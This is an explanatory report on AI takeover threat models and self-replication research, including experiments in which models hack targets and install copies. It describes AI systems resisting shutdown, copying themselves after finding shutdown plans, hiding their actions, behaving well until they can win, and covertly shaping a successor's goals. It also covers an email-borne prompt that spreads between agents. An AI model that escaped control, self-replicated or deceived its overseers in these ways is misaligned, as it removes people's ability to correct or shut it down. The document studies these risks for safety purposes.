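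Although reinforcement learning grew a lot during 2025, Marks and colleagues had no sense that personas had become a worse guide to behaviour. They describe this as an intuition and are unsure whether it will last. In the Hugging Face hack, five months after they wrote, OpenAI's agents may have hidden their actions because they were playing the role of hackers, or because hiding worked. We can't tell which from their behaviour alone, and if training rewards success heavily enough, the two explanations may become hard to separate.

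### Which human comparisons the view supports

If the persona view is roughly right, it's reasonable to ask what a character like this would probably do next. The prediction rests on evidence from training and tests, so it isn't anthropomorphism. We can then expect a model that learns to lie about small things to lie more about large ones, and a model whose persona is a good colleague to act like one in situations its training didn't cover.

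The view revives part of the argument about exploited workers. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting forced labour, since a human in that position would, and that the Assistant might then sabotage its developer. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Because this resentment would come from human writing about injustice, developers could change it by changing the character, which wouldn't work on a real grievance.

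The characters need not be human either. *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, and says that some bundles may be unique to AI. A model trained on text about earlier chatbots may behave more like them than like any person.

This view doesn't imply that a model has hunger, fear of death or a wish for children. In animals, those drives come from bodies and natural selection. A hungry person gets hungrier until they eat, and will usually look for food whatever they are reading. A model may write movingly about hunger, but it won't get hungrier if it is left alone for a week. A model's humanlike claims about itself can also be false, as when Claude told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

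On the persona view, a language model can act afraid of death because it is playing a character who is afraid. Unlike an animal's fear of death, which doesn't vary much with things like the animal's name, the model's resistance to shutdown should then depend on the kind of story it seems to be in, the name it goes by, and what it has read about AIs that accept being switched off.

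## Whether a takeover would require an AI to copy itself

Blair Fix puts the existential risk from AI at precisely zero until an AI has a body that sustains and replicates itself. But software can multiply without a body, and people who talk about an AI "copying itself" may mean any of four things:

- A company starts more instances of a model, using weights it already has and computers it owns or rents.
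- An AI replicates itself onto another machine without human help.
- A prompt or habit spreads from agent to agent. For example, an agent reads an email telling it to forward the email to everyone in its address book. It obeys, and other people's agents then read the email and do the same. No weights move.
- An AI helps to train its successor and passes on some of its own goals or habits.

Any of these might make a takeover easier. Fix's conclusion needs something much stronger, which is that a takeover would be impossible without self-replication.

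### How many instances a company can run

Holden Karnofsky gives the best-known argument that the number of AI systems matters. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on humanity, setting aside why they would. Bostrom and others imagine a superintelligence that invents decisive weapons or manipulates everyone. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could also win if there were enough of them.

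He assumes that the first AI able to do almost any job a person can do at a computer arrives around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

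A rough calculation with numbers closer to today's models illustrates the principle. In training, each token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes only the first two. So the computation that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens could instead generate about 45 trillion. An instance that writes 10 tokens a second, perhaps three times as fast as people talk, writes about 316 million in a year:

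45 trillion ÷ 316 million ≈ 140,000 instances running for a year

The result doesn't depend on how many weights the model has. If the computers did the training in three months, they could run about 570,000 instances at a time. In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

A hundred and forty thousand is closer to the workforce of a large technology company than to several hundred million. By the same calculation, a developer would need to use about 2,000 times as much computation in training to run 300 million instances for a year. Karnofsky's figure therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how much computation it will take to create human-level AI. But even the smaller number supports his more important point, that an AI doesn't have to copy itself to become numerous. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the copying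 because it's profitable.

A large number of instances is not enough for a takeover, since companies already run that many and they mostly answer questions and fix bugs. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. If they did, their numbers would be frightening. But if AIs from different companies had different goals, many might help people against the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AIs collectively want something other than what humans want and are willing to work together. That's true, but much of the disagreement is about whether they would be willing.

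### Copies outside their owner's control

Self-replication matters more in a world where people run few AIs. Karnofsky thinks such a world might be even more dangerous than one with many AIs, because a single AI could copy itself many times and face little competition for server space.

In its 2024 rogue replication threat model, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how an AI might copy itself. In this scenario, an AI gets out of its developer's control, perhaps because someone steals or publishes its weights. It earns money, for instance through email fraud, and uses the money to rent or buy computers. It runs more copies of itself on those computers to earn more money, and it spreads the copies over many hidden sites so that the authorities can't find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that a small share of existing email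 fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Repeated doubling makes self-copying sound unstoppable. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI starts on one device and the number of devices running it doubles every three days. After 60 days, it would be running on 1,048,576 devices (2²⁰). After 99 days, it would be running on about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people on Earth.

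Nothing keeps doubling like this for long. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but they soon run out of food. A rogue AI would run out of suitable computers, or of money to pay for them. A model with a trillion weights is too big for a laptop and needs a server with several of the best data-centre chips, which might rent for $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year. A million such servers would cost about $260 billion a year, and a criminal income of $300 million a year would pay for about 1,100. Each server can run many instances at once, so these instances could still form a formidable criminal gang, but they would be far from rivalling humanity.

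The AI could also hijack computers instead of renting them, but owners tend to notice when someone else is using their most expensive hardware. Smaller models can run on home computers, which are far more common, but these models are less capable. The risk would be greater if small models became good enough to plan and carry out long projects.

Rogue copies would also have to compete with the AI that people run openly. A developer running 140,000 instances of its latest model, with legal access to money and a reliable supply of electricity, could assign some of them to find a few thousand rogue instances of an older model. This is a good reason to doubt that self-replication would be enough for a takeover, but a much weaker one if the developer's own instances sided with the rogue copies.

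A prompt that spreads between agents is much cheaper to copy than a model, because the agents' owners pay for the computing. But the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can stop the prompt by filtering it out or changing the model. A group of agents could get around this by switching to another provider or to a model with published weights. Such a prompt could help a takeover by getting instances working on separate jobs to cooperate, though instances of the same model might not need one, since they may already have the same goals.

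### Natural selection

If AI systems copy themselves with variations, natural selection might eventually give them the drives they currently lack because they did not evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the stronger claim that selection is likely to act on AI even if no AI ever copies itself. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

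Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies sell different models and customise them for different jobs. Developers build new models by reusing the data, code and methods behind old ones. Customers use some models far more than others.

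The second condition is easier to meet than it seems, because "retention does not require reproduction". Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread even though browsers don't reproduce. This is a good answer to the objection that AI can't evolve because it can't reproduce.

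Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread through competition between companies. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they'll sometimes make more money. Its rivals must then adopt the same rule or lose business. Agents may also do well by appearing useful rather than being useful, or by convincing their overseers that an off switch makes an agent less reliable.

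Lewontin's three conditions don't determine whether selfish agents will spread, since all three hold in both of these hypothetical cases. In the first, 10% of the agents in use cut corners, and their number grows by 20% every quarter while the number of careful agents stays the same. After three years, about half of all agents cut corners. In the second, customers and regulators often catch the corner-cutters, so their number shrinks by 20% every quarter instead. After three years, they make up less than 1% of all agents.

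In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this objection by comparing AI to domestic animals. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient dogs because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. They think Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only if nobody controls the selection. In biology, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and controls its own reproduction again. By this standard AI is thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and retire.

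Boudry and Friederich point out that being domesticated doesn't make something safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks's best reply is that competition limits what the breeders can choose. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer even though companies and countries competed. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The comparison works when customers are harmed and can see who caused it, as in a plane crash. But an AI agent that cheats others on its owner's behalf may please its owner, and one that only pretends to have tested some software may please everyone until the software fails. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its workings are harder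 to understand, though they don't think this would favour an instinct to dominate.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without any intent, a standard that would also cover a combine harvester. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Such AIs could reduce people's control, but they needn't resist being switched off. Hendrycks's argument that selfish AIs would fight for their survival therefore needs selection to favour that behaviour in particular.

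### What would change if AI went feral

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that AI would be much more dangerous if it reproduced without human control. Boudry and Friederich think that AIs competing to survive over many generations might well come to resist being switched off. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

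Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that an ecosystem is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry believe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex AI can test only what a system does, and such tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that AI models have already copied themselves in experiments, which opens a route to uncontrolled evolution.

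Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that for thousands of years dog breeders knew nothing about genes and judged dogs by how they looked and behaved. That's true, but a breeder who overlooks a flaw gets one bad dog and can learn from it before breeding the next, whereas a flaw in a model could affect hundreds of thousands of instances at once. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured.

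Even feral AI might not evolve. Computers can copy files almost perfectly, and natural selection requires differences between copies. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any mutation. An AI could introduce variation by editing its copies, but a capable optimiser would have a reason to leave its goal unchanged, since Bostrom lists keeping the same goal as an instrumental goal. The two main arguments for expecting AI to resist shutdown therefore conflict, because the evolutionary argument depends on goals drifting from copy to copy, and the instrumental argument implies that a competent AI has a reason to prevent that drift. Evolution seems more likely to shape AIs that are too limited to control how their copies change.

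### The worm of 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet on 2 November 1988. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing weak passwords, then used each computer to look for others. Morris programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to ignore the result one time in seven in case administrators had faked it. This was so often that copies piled up until many computers were too slow to use. By a common estimate, the program reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time.

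The Morris worm copied itself across a tenth of the internet but gained control of almost nothing. It did nothing with the machines it infected except use them to spread. It had no way to respond when administrators disconnected those machines and programmers published fixes within a day or so. Its author, Robert Morris, was easier to deal with than an AI because a court could convict him, and one did in 1990.

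Copying itself would therefore not be enough for an AI to take over. It would also have to get people or machines to do what it wanted, and keep them doing it after its opponents noticed. The worm is much weaker evidence that people could contain any AI that spreads, because the worm used a few fixed tricks. An AI that was good at hacking could look for a new flaw as soon as someone repaired the old one.

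### Taking over from where it already is

The leaders of a military coup give orders through an existing chain of command, so a few hundred people can end up controlling a country of millions. An AI could be in a similar position if people had already put it in charge of important systems, and it would then have little need to copy itself onto stolen servers. Karnofsky imagines companies using AI for high-level decisions and armies using it to operate drones and aircraft. Hendrycks thinks that shrewd agents would make themselves essential to power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives.

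Access to one system wouldn't be enough, however. An AI that controlled a country's power grid could cause a severe blackout, but engineers would eventually regain control, and other countries would still have their own grids. To gain decisive control over the future, an AI would need access to many important institutions, a very large advantage in ability, or help from people. Coups often fail because some military units refuse to join, and AI systems from different developers might also refuse to join a takeover.

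An AI company is a more promising place to start a takeover because it has the computers, the weights and the staff who build the next model. In 2026 METR concluded that AI models could start small rogue deployments inside all four companies it studied, although Wiblin (2026) explains that the models would struggle to keep these deployments hidden. An AI that wanted more copies of itself could run them on its developer's machines, which are much better suited to running them than anything it could rent with stolen money.

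An AI could also influence its successor. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that AI could significantly automate AI research in the near future. An AI that writes training data or grades a new model's answers could shape the new model's goals. If it succeeded, its goal would carry over to a more capable system without its weights ever leaving the company's servers. The company would pay for the training and release the new model to customers. This is probably the most dangerous of the four kinds of copying, because people would do nearly all the work and might think everything had gone well.

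Passing its goal on to a successor would also be hard. Developers have no reliable way to give a model an exact goal, and an AI might find it just as difficult. The AI would also have to work secretly while people and other models checked what it did. But it might have many attempts, and it could settle for a successor that was only somewhat more sympathetic to its goal.

### Losing control without a rebellion

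Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose control to AI even if no AI were hostile. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI filled most of those roles, they would have less reason to serve people. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, could more easily ignore its citizens, as some governments funded by oil already do. Each step might seem sensible because AI was cheaper or better at the job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gradual loss of human influence could end in an existential catastrophe even without a single transformative advance in AI.

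Grey and Segerie (2025) likewise say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that such systemic risks don't require any one AI to behave badly. *Instrumental succession* also discusses a gradual transfer of agency to AI, and criticises the common assumption that AIs will behave like organisms, which evolved to reproduce.

It's debatable whether this would be a takeover. AI systems would end up with decisive control, and most people wouldn't have wanted that outcome, but no AI would need to have sought it. The scenario requires a very large number of instances, but companies and governments would start all of them.

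The argument about incentives is plausible, but how people would respond is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also require people to keep handing over control for years without effectively resisting. People who are losing their jobs and influence usually complain, and in a democracy they can vote for someone who promises to stop it. But votes may matter less if the government no longer depends on voters for anything else, and a country that slows down may worry about falling behind others.

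### Whether people could just switch it off

Many people think the obvious answer to a dangerous AI is to unplug it, and for most of the AI in use today, that is a good answer. A company can end an instance in a moment, or withdraw a whole model and go back to an earlier one. Fix is right that ChatGPT wouldn't last long if people stopped powering and maintaining its servers.

People have to notice the danger before they can switch an AI off. Karnofsky imagines AIs that find security holes in a company's servers and make it look as if they are all working on the company's business. Most of them would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as people who want a revolution avoid attacking the government alone. The coffee robot likewise leaves its off switch alone as long as an attempt to disable it is likely to fail. So an AI's good behaviour while people can still easily switch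 it off is only limited evidence of how it would behave later. But the AIs would all have to keep the secret. A few clumsy attempts by weaker models could alert people in time, though Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would be enough.

People must also be willing to switch off a dangerous AI, and they become less willing as they come to rely on AI. Nobody would hesitate to shut down a chatbot that threatened a customer, but a government might take days to decide to shut down a system that ran its hospitals and power grid. A company that took its agents offline as a precaution would lose business to competitors that didn't. In gradual disempowerment, people might have a working off switch and still not use it. Samuel Butler had much the same worry in 1863.

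If an AI has copied itself, people also need to find the copies. In the illustration where the number of infected devices doubles every three days, it grows by about 26% a day, so people would have to clear more than a fifth of the devices every day to stop the growth. If they cleared 99.9% once and then stopped, the AI would be back to its old numbers in a month. Quillette gives the discouraging precedent of smallpox, the only human disease people have eradicated, after centuries of effort.

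But a large model can run only on expensive hardware that a few companies make and that uses a lot of electricity, whereas smallpox could infect any unprotected person. That should make copies of the model much easier to find, at least while capable models stay large. People could also follow Boudry's suggestion and use "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt down feral ones. This plan is sensible if the AIs doing the hunting are as docile as they seem, which is less certain because they would probably come from the same few companies as the AI they were hunting.

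Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself, perhaps by recruiting people to rent property and servers on its behalf, until attacking it became as daunting as attacking a small country. He calls this speculative, and it requires the AIs to do many difficult things without a serious mistake. Until then, people have a real advantage because they can turn off the power. They would lose part of that advantage if they let AI train its own successors without close supervision, because switching off a model doesn't remove whatever it has already passed on to them.

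## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

Researchers who test for self-replication require the AI to do more than copy its weights to another computer, which any file-transfer program can do. The AI must also set up the software that runs the weights and the harness that lets the model use tools, and get all of it working without help. Most studies count an attempt as a success if the copy responds to a message.

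Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, also require that the copy can do what the original can and keep running without it. A system built on a closed model like GPT-5 can't meet that standard. It could install its harness on a hundred computers, but every copy would still need OpenAI to run the model, and would stop working if OpenAI cut off access. That's why most of these studies use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

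In most of these tests, researchers tell the model to copy itself, so the results are evidence of its ability to do so, not of how likely it is to try unasked. One exception is a side experiment in which Pan and colleagues gave models an unrelated task and reported that some copied themselves after finding signs that people planned to shut them down. Suppose a model would try to copy itself, unasked, in one of every 10,000 jobs and would succeed in 6% of those attempts. It would make about six unrequested copies per million jobs. A new version that succeeds 80% of the time would make about 80 if it tried just as often, and none if it never tried.

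Even if a model has no propensity to copy itself, the capability could still cause harm, because a person can instruct the model to do it. People have deliberately released computer worms for decades, and some of them would find an obedient model that could spread by itself useful.

A successful test is also more informative than a failed one. One success shows that a model can copy itself, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had a bad harness, run out of time or refused to take part.

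### Tests of separate skills

The first tests split self-replication into smaller tasks. In 2023, METR, which began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested four simple agents on 12 tasks that an AI might need to do to survive and spread without people. The agents completed only the easiest ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran similar tests on their own models in 2024 and early 2025. According to Pan and colleagues, those models could do only a few of the key tasks.

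In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a larger set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, running them on new computers, and keeping the copies going. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of self-replication so far, summarises the RepliBench results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, if one success in ten tries counts as a pass.

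This is less impressive than it sounds. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Self-replication also requires a model to do several of these things in a row, and RepliBench did not test the whole sequence. A model with a 50% chance of success at each of four stages, and only one try at each, would complete all four about 6% of the time.

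Air and colleagues report that the Institute's scores rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that the Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

### Copying to a computer the AI can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to get attention for testing the whole sequence. They reported that two open-weight models made working copies of themselves, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique posted online, answered "Yes and no" to whether the results were worrying. It objected that the research had statistical gaps and described the copies as running on a separate filesystem, which is very different from running on someone else's computer.

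Pan and colleagues, at the same university, followed with a larger study of 32 models. They put each model in a general-purpose harness and told it to replicate itself onto a device it had access to, without telling it how. It had to transfer the files, find out what software was missing, install it, and start both the model and the harness. Each model got ten attempts, with a time limit (two hours for the larger models, for example).

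Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. Each model had only ten attempts, and the success rate rose from one in ten for a model with 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer, to seven in ten for one with 123 billion. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%, and a model that failed all ten times could still have a success rate of 20%. The count of 11 is therefore rough, but it's very unlikely that all of the successes were flukes.

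OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded that stronger models than these posed little risk of self-replication. The harness may explain part of the difference, because Pan and colleagues made each model write down what it understood, what it still lacked, and its next three steps before every action. But the tasks also differed. Setting up a downloaded model on a server you can already log in to is an ordinary job for an IT technician, and doesn't require committing a crime or spending money. The Fudan study shows that models from 2024 could do this job unsupervised, some of them quite reliably. The job is an important part of self-replication, but probably not the hardest.

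### Palisade Research's test

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research required agents to break into the target computer before copying anything to it, a step the Fudan study left out. Each run used two containers, which behave like separate computers, on an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other, the target, ran a website with a single security flaw that the researchers had planted. The agent got one prompt and no further help, and the run counted as a success if a model on the target answered questions.

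The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the weights of the Claude and GPT models, so those models couldn't copy their own and copied Qwen3.5-122B's instead.

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
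| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |

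The jump from 6% to 81% took nine months and is much too large to be luck. The older models mostly failed after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight and got a working copy in two. The failures came after the break-in partly because the targets were so easy to hack, and partly because moving about 119 gigabytes and starting a large model on an unfamiliar machine is fiddly.

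Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but it installed a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying itself. On the open internet, any further spread would have depended on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds much less often. By the strict definition of self-replication, the best result is Qwen3.6-27B's 16 working copies in 48 runs. That model is also more worrying than its size suggests, because it runs on one data-centre chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour, and it should fit on the best gaming graphics cards.

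The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. That is reasonable for a test of capability, but it makes the models look more willing than they were. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and produced a working copy in 12 of its 82 total runs (15%). Refusals aren't a dependable safeguard, because some went away when the researchers described the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

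### Copies that make copies

A worm spreads only if its copies can make further copies, so Air and colleagues also saved copies of Qwen3.5-122B that agents had set up and told them to attack a new target. These second-generation attempts succeeded in 10 of 114 runs. Third-generation attempts succeeded in 6 of 94 runs, after the researchers excluded 327 refusals. A copy that refuses the instruction makes no further copies, so spread depends on the model's propensity to follow the instruction as well as its capability.

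The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If a copy makes *n* attempts and each succeeds with probability *s*, it makes *n* × *s* copies on average. At the third generation's success rate of about 6%, a copy would need at least 16 attempts. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts might take 8 to 16 hours. That would often be quick enough, since the study cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. But the copy would also need to find 16 suitable computers to attack, whereas the researchers gave their copies the address of each target.

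In one demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. At the model's 33% success rate on the first target, three successes in a row would happen about one time in 27, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not that it's typical.

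Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. None had a firewall for its web application, software to detect intruders, or limits on repeated requests. Each also kept a login for the whole computer in a place where real websites rarely keep one. The researchers expect the main difficulty in the real world to be finding servers that have the right chips and that a current open-weight model could reach and hack.

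### A worm on a mixed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues partly addressed the shortage of suitable computers by building a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip, or GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices, all with common security flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

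The worm spread to 20.4 machines on average, and in some runs it reached seven generations. If it started on one machine, the number of infected machines doubled roughly every day and a half. It also read published security warnings to break into some machines through flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. The Morris worm of 1988 couldn't do this because it had only a few fixed methods of attack.

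Most machines on a network like this don't have a GPU that can run a language model. On those machines the worm installed only its harness, which sent questions to an infected machine with such a GPU. So the average of 20.4 is the number of copies of the worm, and there were fewer copies of the AI. If defenders cleaned the machines with GPUs, the remaining copies of the worm couldn't be used to plan an attack until they connected to another model. But defenders couldn't stop every copy by disconnecting a single machine.

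Much of the worm's success came from its harness. Guan and colleagues argue that small models can reason well enough to hack but don't know enough, so they designed a harness that splits the work into phases and supplies the relevant facts. They have kept the details private. An AI that decided to spread by itself would have to write such a harness or find one. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might survive longer.

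### Anthropic's television boxes

A model running on household devices would be harder to get rid of than one in a data centre, which people can usually find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) predict that small models may be able to spread across devices like smart ovens and television boxes within months. The paper describes several experiments, which news reports tended to treat as one. No single experiment showed a model copying itself from one household device to another.

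In one experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, since no box had enough memory for the whole model. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), the researchers set this up by hand, so the experiment tested whether the hardware could run a model, not whether an AI could install one. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. If it had to write 50,000 tokens to take over another set of boxes, it would need about a day and a half, not counting time spent reading. A second copy would need another 15 boxes.

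In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, installed Llama 3.1-8B, not a copy of itself, and got it running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. When later attempts had notes from failed ones, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations. The researchers also let Qwen ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but 量子位 says this didn't help because Qwen failed to come up with useful questions.

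The only experiment in which anything spread used eight cloud computers to simulate Android devices on a network cut off from the internet. The researchers put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy its files to them, start a working model on each and repeat the process from there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. The smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

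The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the simplifications, which Zhou and Freeman themselves disclosed. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on how well this would work in the real world. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and it again installed Llama 3.1-8B. A large model therefore spread a smaller, less capable one, and switching off the server would have stopped the copying. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman's admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

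Zhou and Freeman estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call the date a rough estimate. They think that soon after, small models may be able to spread as worms, carrying their own weights from device to device, and they expect the number of copies to double every few days. Small models will plausibly catch up, since they have done so repeatedly. It's less clear whether matching GLM-5.2 in a simulation without logins would let them spread through real homes.

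Smaller models also trade ability for speed. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion weights on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's TV boxes. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the 26-billion-weight model on its 15 boxes. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices and asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list, it wrote the command anyway. The test covered only six prompts on one evening, but a model that invents devices would be bad at breaking into computers.

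### Reactions to the Anthropic study

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, was the harshest critic. He wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't support the headline. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

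The complaint about instructions would be a good objection to citing the study as evidence that AI wants to reproduce, but not to a test of capability, which has to give the model instructions. The complaint about logins is stronger. Real devices often have terrible security, but a worm has to get past whatever security there is, and this study doesn't show how often GLM-5.2 could. The objection about the separate server is probably the best, because it means that the part of the system that did the thinking never replicated.

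Other reactions were milder. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised objections similar to Kurtzer's, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Ars Technica, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), wrote that the finding was "necessarily tempered" by the significant challenges the experiment had revealed, but that it still raised concerns about new forms of computer worm.

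Even a successful worm of this kind might not have much computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. By their estimate, as reported by 量子位, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, but the copies would be so slow that together they would produce only about as much text as 40 H100 chips in a data centre. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, renting those chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour. Hijacked boxes have one big advantage over rented chips, which is that no rental company can cut them off. But internet providers could fairly easily notice a worm that moved gigabytes of data between television boxes.

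### A different meaning of self-replication

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes tiny models, with about 1.2 million weights each, that reproduce inside a sealed program. Unlike some papers on self-replicating models, it is not about escape. Each model has a "genome", a text that works both as a program and as training data. The parent runs the genome to build a trainer, which trains a new model on the same text. The new model then writes out its own genome, and any mistakes it makes are the mutations.

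The sealed program stops the offspring from copying the parent's file, which would produce no variation. The experiment therefore provides inherited differences that selection could act on, which Boudry and Friederich found missing from most computer viruses. This is a neat way to study evolution, but models this small can't hack anything, and a large model could make more copies of itself by copying a file instead of retraining itself from scratch.

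### Company policies on replication

Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication without human help at the highest level of risk in their threat models. Air and colleagues report that two of the three had already begun to change their formal policies by then or have changed them since.

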